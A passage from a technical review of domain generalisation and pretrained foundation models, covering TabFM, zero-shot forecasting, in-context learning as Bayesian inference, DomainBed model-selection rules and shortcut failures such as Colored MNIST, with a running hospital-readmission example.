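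When developers call a pretrained model for tabular data zero-shot, they usually mean only that its weights stay fixed, while its input still contains labelled rows from the target. For example, a hospital would enter the records of a few hundred discharged patients with their outcomes, followed by the record of today's patient, without an outcome. This is in-context learning, which is few-shot under the definition used here.

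In the running example, suppose that pretraining has taught a model the slope, the average baseline $m$ and the between-domain variance of 4. Given $k$ labelled patients from the target, the best estimate of its baseline is

$$\hat a_T=\frac{4k}{4k+1}\,\bar r_T+\frac{1}{4k+1}\,m,$$

where $\bar r_T$ is the average of $y-\beta x$ among those patients. The expected error is $1+4/(4k+1)$, which is 5 with no labelled patients, 1.8 with one and 1.1 with ten. So one labelled patient is worth about as much as the target's average severity score when that score has a correlation of 0.9 with the baseline.

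### TabFM

*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model for tables. The model has about 400 million parameters and was trained only on artificial tables.

1. Draw a random causal graph, in which each variable depends on others through randomly chosen functions.
2. Generate tables from such graphs, with up to 100 columns and random amounts of missing data and label noise.
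3. Split the rows of each table into labelled examples and queries.
4. Predict the queries' outcomes in one pass and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

The tables grew from 2,048 to 16,384 rows during training. For a real table, the model condenses each row into a list of numbers, and 24 further layers compare the queries with the labelled rows. Queries cannot use information from one another, so TabFM does not benefit from the target's unlabelled patients, whereas ICRM uses them as context.

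TabArena ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. A standard random forest is fixed at 1,000. TabFM scored 1,785, the highest of any pretrained model with default settings. It won 72% of its comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5, which trains and combines many models for each dataset. Its lead over the next pretrained model was 82 points for numerical outcomes but less than one point for classification. Two extended versions of TabFM, which transform the table before passing it to the same frozen weights, ranked higher.

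TabArena uses cross-validation, so the labelled rows come from the same dataset as the rows to be predicted. Its ranking therefore measures how well a model learns from labelled data in the target domain. An analyst without such data could instead give TabFM labelled patients from the source hospitals. TabFM would then replace pooled training and might predict better than an ordinary model trained on the pooled data. In the running example, however, its expected error could not fall below 5, because nothing in the input depends on $a_T$.

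### A hundred labels, then none

Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, tested TabFM with and without target labels. The data come from 1,000 American adults who each completed 26 choice tasks about risk, delay, losses and sharing money. In each task, a person reads down a list of paired options and marks the row where they switch from one option to the other. The model predicts that row.

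The main test hid each of 100 people's answers in one of eight kinds of decision. For each hidden task, TabFM received the person's choices in the other kinds and the choices of 100 other people, including their answers to the hidden task. Its average error was 3.54 rows, 17.4% less than the 4.29 rows from always predicting the median of the training sample. Aguiar then shuffled the visible choices between people, which kept the spread of answers in each task but mixed different people's choices in each history. The error rose to 4.55 rows, higher than the error from predicting the median.

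So the gain comes from regularities within people, such as a link between how someone treats risk and how they treat delay. But TabFM also had 100 labels for the exact task, from which it could learn the form of that link. In a stricter test, which Aguiar calls exploratory, the labelled rows came only from other tasks. Numerical columns described each task by its payoffs, probabilities and delays. The table gives the average error as a share of the list's length. Extra Trees is an ensemble of randomised decision trees fitted from scratch to the same rows.

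| Labels available | TabFM | Extra Trees | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the target task | 0.227 | – | 0.273 |
| None for the target task, some for similar tasks | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.279 |
| None for that whole kind of decision | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.281 |

The rows involve different people, so they are only roughly comparable. The gain over the median was 17% with target labels, 7% with labels only for other tasks, and about 1% when the whole kind of decision was new. Without target labels, Extra Trees was slightly better than the pretrained model in one test and level with it in the other. In a separate comparison on all 1,000 people, with 100 target labels, TabFM's error was 4% lower than that of Extra Trees.

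Part of the failure may come from the software around the model, which deletes any column that is constant across the labelled rows and clips the new rows' values to the range found in the labelled ones. If no labelled task involves a delay, the software deletes the delay column, so the model gets no information about the delay that makes the new task different. An analyst who describes a target hospital by a feature that no source hospital has would have the same problem.

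Another of Aguiar's results relied on labels from the target task, though it is easy to mistake for label-free transfer. Aguiar fitted a single rule for valuing options on top of TabFM's internal representation, leaving out all outcomes from one kind of decision. The rule then predicted 63% of the choices in that kind to within two rows, compared with 40% for the median. But as Aguiar points out, the representation came from an input with 100 labels for the target task.

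### A series' past as its labels

Pretrained forecasters that are called zero-shot still use labelled data from the series they predict. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines zero-shot forecasting as conditioning on a series' observed history without estimating any parameters for it. That history is a set of labels. Last Monday's sales, for example, are an outcome that could have been predicted from earlier sales, so a long series contains many labelled examples of how its past relates to its future. A new product with no sales yet has no such examples to give the model.

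The meta-learning account of zero-shot forecasting goes back to *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2020). Classical methods such as ARIMA, which predicts from a series' recent values and errors, run only the inner loop. They fit a few parameters to one series using rules a statistician chose in advance. Meta-learning instead learns the fitting rules from many series.

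Oreshkin and colleagues studied N-BEATS, a network with a chain of blocks. Each block produces part of the forecast and a reconstruction of its input. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the input, passes the remainder to the next block and adds up the partial forecasts. Each block's input therefore depends on the series, and Oreshkin and colleagues interpret each subtraction as one step of the inner loop.

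N-BEATS was trained on M4, a collection of 100,000 mostly economic and business series, and applied unchanged to other collections. DeepAR is another neural forecaster. The table gives percentage errors, measured differently for each collection.

| Target collection | Best earlier method listed | N-BEATS trained on the target collection | N-BEATS trained on M4 | DeepAR trained on M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
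| M3 (business and economics) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Tourism | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 24.8 |
| Electricity use | 7 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Road traffic | 15 | 11 | 15 | 36 |
| FRED (economic statistics) | 12.2 | 11.5 | 11.6 | – |

N-BEATS lost little accuracy when transferred to the three collections that resemble M4, but lost more on electricity and traffic. Its accuracy also depended on the source data: when trained on FRED instead of M4, it had an error of 26% on traffic, compared with 15% for ARIMA.

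To test the meta-learning interpretation, Oreshkin and colleagues gave every block the same weights, so adding blocks added steps but no new weights. Going from one block to many lowered the error by 1.2% on M3 and 7.8% on tourism. This fits an inner loop that improves with more steps, though the extra steps might help for other reasons.

Current pretrained forecasters usually beat simple methods on public benchmarks. Across the 30 datasets in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), the two versions of Chronos-Bolt had average scaled errors of 0.88 and 0.90, against 1.41 for a naive forecast and 1.64 for ARIMA. A few datasets dominate these averages, and one older pretrained model, Lag-Llama, did worse than the naive forecast. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) also finds that pretrained models consistently beat statistical ones on ten live datasets. The advantage can be large for seasonal series.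 On one such dataset in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the best pretrained models had errors of about 4% over 12 steps, against 14% for ARIMA. But *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison on cloud-computing data in which repeating the value from one season earlier beat every pretrained model at every horizon.

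It is hard to know how much of the advantage comes from having trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of those datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes this direct leakage from indirect leakage, where the training data contain a closely related series, such as another sensor's readings of the same weather on the same days. The size of the indirect effect is still largely unknown, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

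Ebrahim and colleagues avoided both kinds of leakage by simulating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They compared Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, with automatic versions of classical methods over 12 steps. Neither approach was better overall. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods did worst on series with only two seasonal cycles, which are too few to fit a seasonal model. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

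This matches the formula for $\hat a_T$. Knowledge from other series matters most when the target's history is short, and a method fitted to the target catches up when the history is long and the method suits it. The comparison somewhat favoured the classical methods, because Ebrahim and colleagues gave them the true season length and gave TimesFM-3 only the raw series.

TimesFM-3 showed no advantage on intermittent demand, where most periods have no sales. When forecasting 25 to 48 steps ahead, it and two other pretrained models predicted a decline in a process that had levelled off. On 101 macroeconomic series recorded after the documented end of its training data, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the classical methods.

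### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, model pretraining as a stream of tasks from one distribution. Each task is a function drawn at random, with noisy examples of it. Under squared error, the best possible in-context predictor averages over all the functions that could have produced the examples, giving more weight to those that fit better. This is the Bayesian posterior mean, and $\hat a_T$ is a simple case. For any model $M$ that receives $k$ labelled examples $D_k$, the error on top of the noise is

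$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid D_k)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

More pretraining can shrink the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which is the same for every model and falls only with more target labels. In the running example, this variance is $4/(4k+1)$ with $k$ target labels, so without labels even the best pretraining cannot bring the error below 5.

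Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. The gap is at most of order $q/(nK)+1/K$, plus a term for the size of the network, where $K$ is the number of pretraining tasks, $n$ the number of examples in each and $q$ the number of features the network learns. Adding examples to each task does not reduce the $1/K$ term, much as extra records per hospital cannot replace extra hospitals. They also show that the error from not knowing a task's type, such as whether a relation is straight or curved, shrinks exponentially with the number of labelled examples.

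These results assume that the target task comes from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki also allow the inputs to shift, which adds a penalty to the Bayes gap proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, let the tasks themselves come from a different distribution. Omitting constants and a smaller term, their bound on the excess error is

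$$K^{-1/s}+n^{-1/d}+k^{-1/d}+C\cdot\mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q).$$

Here $s$ measures how varied the tasks are, $d$ is the total number of inputs and outcomes, and $\mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of pretraining tasks and target tasks. Only target labels reduce the third term, and with $k=0$ the formula sets no limit on the error. The bound is also loose. With ten inputs and one outcome, halving the third term takes 2,048 times as many labels.

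The table uses the running example to show how such a penalty works. It gives the expected error of a model that has learned its pretraining tasks perfectly, in three cases. In the first, the pretraining tasks match the target's distribution. In the second, their average baseline is off by 5. In the third, the average is right but the variance between tasks is 0.1 instead of 4, so the model gives too little weight to the target's own labels.

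| Target labels | Matching tasks | Average off by 5 | Tasks too similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The distance $\mathbb W_1$ is 5 in the second case and about 1.3 in the third. Without labels, the larger distance harms predictions far more. With ten labels, the smaller distance does more harm, because a model that assumes small differences between domains is slower to correct a wrong average than one that assumes large differences. A single distance cannot capture this reversal, and measuring the distance would also require outcomes from the target tasks.

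### Retrieving similar rows

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, doubt that the Bayesian account explains how tabular models work, since that account requires the pretraining tasks to cover the target. They trained 88 models from scratch, each on a single real table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table of pixels, could predict Californian house prices from labelled examples. Another, trained on a table about colleges, came close to the performance of a random forest on two standard benchmark suites.

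The number of columns in the training table predicted success far better than the number of rows. Each training step picks one column as the outcome and some of the others as inputs, so a table with more columns yields more tasks. Shaheen and colleagues found that models trained on only five such tasks did barely better than chance, while models trained on tens of thousands of tasks from the same tables did well.

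Shaheen and colleagues propose that these models learn a general way to find labelled rows that resemble the new one and combine their outcomes, much like a nearest-neighbour method. They give two main pieces of evidence:

- They gave each model labelled rows followed by the same rows without labels. Models that recovered the labels well also did well on ordinary prediction, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 88 models.
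- They forced each attention layer to compare rows by a symmetric similarity score. This raised the average AUC of three weak models by 0.109 and lowered that of three strong ones by only 0.003.

The evidence is only suggestive, because a model that learns well from examples in some other way might also be good at copying labels. Shaheen and colleagues say that they cannot rule out other mechanisms, and that the findings may not carry over to models trained only on synthetic tables, as TabFM was. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because the Bayesian answer in the running example is an average of the target's labels, pulled slightly towards $m$.

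Under both accounts, a hospital with no labels has no local outcomes to retrieve, so the most similar labelled rows come from other hospitals and carry those hospitals' outcomes. In the Dutch case, a model of this kind given the two source hospitals' records would match the third hospital's heart-surgery patients with those at OLVG, and would probably overestimate their risk much as the merged model did.

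Columns that describe the hospital could lead the model to give more weight to patients from similar hospitals, as the kernel on domains does in marginal transfer learning. This might work well with hundreds of source hospitals, but in the Dutch case every heart-surgery patient the model could retrieve would still come from OLVG.

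## Choosing and testing a model when the target cannot be seen

Episodic training, unlabelled inputs, descriptions and pretrained models all give an analyst something to try at a new hospital, and all of them have settings to choose. Without outcomes from that hospital, the analyst can only practise on hospitals that do have them. A sound order of work is:

1. Train a pooled model and tune it as carefully as anything that might replace it.
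2. Set aside one source hospital as a test. Keep its outcomes out of every decision, and give each method only what the real target will supply, such as a description or a batch of unlabelled records.
3. Choose each method's settings using the other hospitals, with the same number of trials for every method.
4. Retrain each method with its chosen settings on all the other hospitals, and score it once on the test hospital.
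5. Repeat this with each hospital as the test. Report every score, the worst score, and the difference between methods at each hospital.
6. Train the preferred method on all the hospitals and use it at the target.

The running example shows why step 5 requires every score. The four hospitals have baselines of 7, 10, 11 and 12, and we predict each one from the mean of the other three.

| Baseline of the hospital left out | Mean of the other three | Expected squared error |
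|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 9.67 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 9.33 | 8.1 |

The average error is 7.2, but no hospital's error is close to that. The target's error could also be higher than the worst score, since a new hospital has a 40% chance of falling outside the range of four sources.

### Three ways to choose settings

Step 3 is hard because the settings that work best for familiar hospitals may not work best for a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three rules for choosing settings. Suppose there are four domains, A to D, with D as the test domain, and 20 candidate settings.

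- **Pooled validation.** Train one model per setting on 80% of the records from A, B and C, and keep the setting that does best on the other 20%. This assumes that the target resembles the merged sources.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, train three models, each on two of the three sources, and score each on the source it did not see. Keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all three. This takes 60 models plus the retraining, and it assumes that sources and target are draws from one distribution over domains.
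- **The "oracle".** Keep the setting that does best on labelled records from D itself. This assumes target labels, which the analyst does not have, so it is useful only for measuring how much better a perfect choice of settings could be.

Pooled validation can select the wrong model when hospitals differ in their outcomes. In the running example, suppose one candidate predicts with the average baseline of the four source hospitals. Another identifies each source hospital from quirks in its records and uses that hospital's baseline. At an unfamiliar hospital, the second model uses the baseline of whichever source hospital the records resemble, which is no better than picking one at random.

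| Estimate of expected squared error | Average baseline | Recognises the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 6.3 | 9 |
| True value at a new hospital | 6 | 9 |

Pooled validation selects the second model, which is worse at a new hospital, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation selects the right one. The leave-one-domain-out estimate of 6.3 is slightly pessimistic because each trial model is trained on three hospitals instead of four.

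The oracle fails in a different way. If the candidate settings shift the predicted baseline up or down by different amounts, choosing among them with target labels amounts to estimating $a_T$. The error could then fall well below 5, even though the method has learned nothing that would help at another hospital.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such. They allowed their own oracle only one evaluation on the target per setting, after a fixed amount of training. Without a limit like this, a researcher could train on the target.

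Target labels can also influence the settings indirectly, because researchers decide which range of settings to search and may have seen earlier results on the same test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing each trained model on several unseen domains at once, since it is harder to tune one model to fit all of them. On three of the image styles in the DomainNet collection, choosing settings with target labels raised accuracy by 0.82 points when each model had one test domain, and by 0.53 points when it had three. On photographs with different backgrounds, the gain fell from 1.26 points to 0.72. An analyst with ten hospitals could likewise set aside three at a time and test a single model on all three.

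### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The July 2020 version covers seven image datasets: recoloured digits, rotated digits, photographs from four older collections (VLCS), PACS, OfficeHome, wildlife-camera pictures from four locations (TerraIncognita), and DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles. It includes nine methods, including pooled training and MLDG.

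Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each target domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published under the same title covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks, and its figures differ slightly. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in both versions. In the published version, CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of a network's features match across domains, had the highest average accuracy under all three rules.

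| How settings were chosen | Pooled, 2020 | MLDG, 2020 | Pooled, 2021 | MLDG, 2021 | CORAL, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 66.8% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

MLDG and pooled training are practically tied. MLDG's lead under leave-one-domain-out looks like noise, because most of it comes from a different dataset in each version. In 2020 it came mostly from the recoloured digits, where both methods had below 40% accuracy on a two-class task. In 2021 it came mostly from the wildlife cameras, where MLDG had been slightly behind in 2020.

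Choosing settings with target labels improved pooled training by about two points, more than any method gained over pooled training when both were tuned the same way. A paper that uses target labels to tune its own method but not the baseline can therefore report a clear improvement even if the method is no better.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also state in 2021 that no method beat pooled training by more than one point under any of the rules, but in their own table CORAL was 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out. They add that no improvement over pooled training was statistically significant, and advise practitioners to use pooled training or CORAL.

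Pooled validation gave higher accuracy than leave-one-domain-out, which seems to conflict with the hospital example. In the 2020 version, over three quarters of the gap for pooled training came from the recoloured digits. That dataset has only three domains, so when the target and one source are left out, each trial model learns from a single domain. On the other six datasets the gap was 0.8 points. These images also suit pooled validation because, unlike in the hospital example, one classifier can be right in every style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their result does not make pooled validation the right rule.

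The published version also includes two methods that use unlabelled target inputs, marginal transfer learning and ARM. With pooled validation they averaged 66.2% and 66.1%, slightly below pooled training. This is a weak test of either method because a single PACS image already shows its style, so a batch adds little, and because the benchmark used batches of eight images to train ARM, whereas Zhang and colleagues typically used 50.

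A bigger network mattered more than the choice of method. On the five datasets without digits, using a 50-layer network instead of an 18-layer version raised the accuracy of pooled training from 58.0% to 63.3%. With the larger network, pooled training reached 85.7% on PACS in the 2020 version, above the 83.6% that Balaji and colleagues had reported for MetaReg with a network of the same size. Published accuracies can also fall when methods are tested under the same conditions. RSC, a method that repeatedly hides the features a network relies on most, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, where pooled training reached 85.5%.

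Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their result does not refute earlier work, and that some rivals might beat pooled training if they were implemented equally well. In 2021 they add that a broad negative claim holds only for the setting in which it was tested. They also point out that many of the methods become pooled training at certain settings, for example when the weight of an extra penalty is zero. A well-tuned rival should therefore at least match pooled training.

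### Better-tuned pooled training

DomainBed tuned the learning rate, batch size and a few other settings of pooled training, but left much of the training recipe fixed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) changed the rest in *ERM++*. They trained until accuracy on held-out source data stopped improving, instead of for a fixed number of steps. They also started from better pretrained weights, trained the new final layer alone before the rest of the network, and averaged the weights over training. After choosing the training length, they retrained on all the source data, including the fifth they had held out for validation.

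The table gives average accuracy with a 50-layer network over DomainBed's five non-digit datasets. SWAD is a form of weight averaging, and MIRO keeps the trained features close to the pretrained ones.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MLDG | 63.6% |
| Pooled training, earlier tuning | 64.2% |
| Pooled training with MIRO | 65.9% |
| Pooled training with SWAD | 66.9% |
| Pooled training with MIRO and SWAD | 68.1% |
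| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4% |

MIRO added 1.7 points to the older baseline but only 0.5 to ERM++, so ordinary tuning could provide much of its apparent advantage. Retraining on the held-out source data added 1.2 points by itself and requires only extra computing time. On VLCS, however, ERM++ reached 78.0%, below the 79.1% of pooled training with SWAD.

Teterwak and colleagues did not give MLDG the same improvements as ERM++, so the comparison is uneven. The 5.3-point gap shows how much tuning helps, but not whether an equally well-tuned MLDG would outperform ERM++.

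Papers on new methods continue to report gains on the DomainBed datasets. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that features should match only across groups of domains that share a pattern, because matching them across every domain discards useful information. Their model sends each input to several small sub-networks, each of which aligns its own group of domains. The training loss has four extra terms, each with its own weight. Someone with data from a handful of hospitals would have to choose all four weights without target labels, so it matters how the paper's loss weights were set and whether the pooled model got as many trials and the same averaging of model weights.

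### Several kinds of input at once

The largest recent test of this kind is MMDG-Bench, from *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026). It trained 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text, on six datasets and 95 transfer tasks. It compares pooled training with eight other methods, none of them a meta-learner, so it is evidence about specialised methods in general rather than meta-learning in particular. It ran each method with its default settings and in ten random trials, and used pooled validation to choose among them.

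| Task | Pooled training | Best of the other eight | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Faults in motors at different speeds | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in different languages | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The action rows use video and sound. The motor gain is large, but the "best" column is a kind of oracle, because identifying the winner requires the target's labels. On the first task, each method's accuracy typically varied by 1.4 points between repeated runs. Even if all eight competing methods were just as good as pooled training, the best of them would beat it by about 1.2 points on average after three runs each. That is over half of the 2.0-point lead in the table.

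A method's success on one task also does not predict its success on the next. MBCD did best on kitchens but came last on motors, with 69.1%. An analyst who chose it for its kitchen results would have done slightly worse on motors than with pooled training.

The motor average also hides much lower accuracy in one domain. Pooled training found the right fault 76% to 84% of the time in three of the four operating conditions, but only 42% of the time in the fourth, where the best method reached 51%. When models were trained on only one operating condition, accuracy in one of the transfers was below 19% for every method.

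Some of the gap between the last two columns may be impossible to close without training on the target, because such a model learns how inputs relate to outcomes there, which source data may not reveal. How much of the gap a better method could close in MMDG-Bench is unknown.

### When the pretraining data resemble the target

Almost every network in these image benchmarks starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, or on an even larger collection from the web. If the target also consists of photographs, the network may already be able to classify them before training on any source domain.

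Yu and colleagues tested this by training a 50-layer network in two ways. They updated either every layer on the source domains or only the final layer, in which case the model relied mostly on what it had learned from ImageNet.

| Target | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average of four styles | 67.9% | 65.5% |
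| Wildlife cameras, average of four locations | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On PACS photographs and on OfficeHome, learning more from the sources either didn't help or did harm. This pattern mostly followed the images' distance from ImageNet on a standard measure, which was 104 for PACS photographs and 210 for sketches. A method that only protects the pretrained weights can therefore rank higher without being any better at transferring what it learns from the source domains. When Yu and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet without labels, training only the final layer no longer worked well. It reached 43.4% on OfficeHome, against 57.3% for training the whole network. They recommend comparing methods using such weights or no pretraining, and the ranking of the ten methods they re-tested changed under these rules.

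Another approach is to divide the test images by how well a pretrained image-and-text model already matches them to their labels. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) does this for five DomainBed datasets, then evaluates methods separately on the well-matched and poorly matched images. The split needs some care, because most of the images with the very lowest match scores turned out to be mislabelled.

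The effect is large with models pretrained on web data. In MMDG-Bench, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, classified the actions of people, animals and cartoon figures with 91.1% accuracy without any training on the source domains, compared with 71.0% for the best method trained on them. On kitchen actions filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint, the same CLIP model reached 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for pooled training. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* likewise reports leading results on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet with a CLIP model that uses no source images. A model can therefore score highly on those datasets without learning anything from the source domains.

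Someone who only wants good predictions has no reason to avoid pretraining, but it can distort estimates of how well a model will do on the target. If the held-out domains resemble the pretraining data and the real target does not, leave-one-domain-out scores will be too high. An analyst should include a pretrained model without further training among the candidates, and look most closely at results on the held-out domains that the pretraining data are least likely to cover.

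### How little four domains show

Even a perfectly clean test has few domains to work with. With pooled validation in the 2020 version of DomainBed, pooled training classified 88.1% of paintings, 77.9% of cartoons, 97.8% of photographs and 79.1% of sketches correctly. The mean is 85.7% and the standard deviation 9.2. The prediction interval used earlier for hospital baselines then gives, for a fifth style,

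$$85.7\ \pm\ 3.18\times 9.2\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac14}\ \approx\ 86\pm33 .$$

The range runs from 53% to 119%, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Calculating it on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, keeps it below 100% but widens it to between 11% and 99.8%. Random guessing among seven classes is right 14% of the time, so four domains alone rule out almost no accuracy between chance and perfect.

The interval is also optimistic because it is calculated as if the four styles were independent draws from a population of styles. In fact, researchers chose the styles, and any two of the four models share two of their three source domains.

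Small reported error bars do not help, because they come from repeating the study with new random seeds, which does not capture changes in the code or the search range, let alone differences between domains. In the 2020 version, the pooled method's accuracy on paintings had a standard error of 0.1 points over three repetitions, but in the published version the same method scored 84.7%, 3.4 points lower.

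Comparing two methods is easier than forecasting either one, because hard domains are hard for both. Write the accuracy of method $m$ in domain $d$ as

$$A_{md}=c_m+h_d+e_{md},$$

where $c_m$ is the general quality of the method, $h_d$ is how easy the domain is, and $e_{md}$ is everything particular to that combination. Subtracting one method's accuracy from the other's in the same domain removes $h_d$, which varies most.

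| PACS style | Pooled training | MLDG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 88.1% | 89.1% | +1.0 |
| Cartoons | 77.9% | 78.8% | +0.9 |
| Photographs | 97.8% | 97.0% | −0.8 |
| Sketches | 79.1% | 74.4% | −4.7 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the accuracies. Their mean is −0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.2 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two averages as coming from unrelated domains, the interval would be about ±17 points. Even the paired interval is too wide to distinguish a useful gain from a harmful loss. Most of MLDG's disadvantage comes from sketches, which also supplied more than half of its advantage in the original experiments of Li and colleagues.

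The full DomainBed suite allows a more precise comparison because it has 31 target domains. In the 2020 results with pooled validation, MLDG did better than pooled training in 16 domains, worse in 12 and the same in three. MLDG's average difference from pooled training was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +0.4 under the generous assumption that the domains are independent. This is good evidence against a large average advantage for MLDG on similar images, but it doesn't show how MLDG would perform on hospital data.

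The standard deviation of the 31 differences was 1.4 points. If differences between methods varied that much from hospital to hospital, an analyst would need about 17 held-out hospitals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of one point. With four hospitals, the sensible default is the tuned pooled model, unless another method outperforms it by a wide margin at every hospital or uses information about the target that the pooled model lacks.

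## Known failures, warning signs and when to collect labels

A tuned pooled model can score well at every source hospital and still fail at a new one. In most documented failures, the source data contained a warning sign, but it was usually faint.

### A shortcut that reverses

Colored MNIST, DomainBed's set of recoloured digits, is the standard example. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, as in the earlier experiment with up to 192 recoloured domains. Each image also has one of two colours, which matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

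When the third domain is the target, colour is right 85% of the time in the merged sources and shape is right 75% of the time. Colour is right and shape wrong in 21% of images, while the reverse holds in 11%, so the most accurate rule always follows colour. That rule scores 85% on the sources and 10% on the target. The same calculation explains the results of pooled training on all three targets.

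| How often colour matches the label in the target | Average match in the two sources | Best rule for the merged sources | Its accuracy in the target | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 10.0% |

Learning the colour rule was reasonable here, because it would have beaten the shape rule by ten points if the target had resembled the sources.

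With pooled validation, all nine methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared in 2020 scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed domain. For some methods, much of the problem was the choice of settings. IRM, designed to find stable relations, reached 65.2% when its settings were chosen using target labels, so the search did produce models that relied mostly on shape. Pooled validation did not select them because a colour model scores 85% on held-out source images and a shape model at most 75%. Even when settings were chosen using target labels, pooled training reached only 30.0% and MLDG 30.4%.

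Leave-one-domain-out validation did not solve the problem either. A model trained on the 90% domain and scored on the 80% domain still gets 80% from colour, so validation again favours models that rely on colour. When the reversed domain is one of the sources, a model trained on the 90% domain alone gets about 10% on the reversed one, whereas a model that has learned nothing gets 50%. Validation then favours settings that barely learn, which is probably why the accuracy of pooled training on the two ordinary targets fell from about 73% to 46%. A held-out score well below chance is a strong warning that some feature predicts opposite labels in different sources.

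When the reversed domain is the target, the only warning sign is that colour's accuracy differs between the sources (90% and 80%) while shape's does not. Two domains give little information about how much colour's accuracy can vary, so its prediction interval for a new domain, calculated on the log-odds scale, runs from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. An analyst can also shuffle the colours among the source images, which lowers the colour model's accuracy from 85% to about 50% and leaves the shape model's at 75%. With hospital records, the analyst can shuffle one column at a time to see which ones the model depends on, then ask someone at the new hospital whether those columns mean the same thing there.

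### Models moved between hospitals

The Dutch readmission data contained a warning sign before anyone tried the merged model at the third hospital. Dam and colleagues tested each hospital's own model at the other hospitals. The OLVG model lost only 0.3 points of AUROC at Maasstad, compared with Maasstad's own model. The Maasstad model lost 5.0 points at OLVG, which, unlike Maasstad, has heart-surgery patients. The merged model later lost 5.4 points at the third hospital. The larger of the two earlier losses predicted this better than their average of 2.7 points. At the third hospital, the merged model did only 0.6 points better than the OLVG model alone, and the losses varied by about two points between repetitions.

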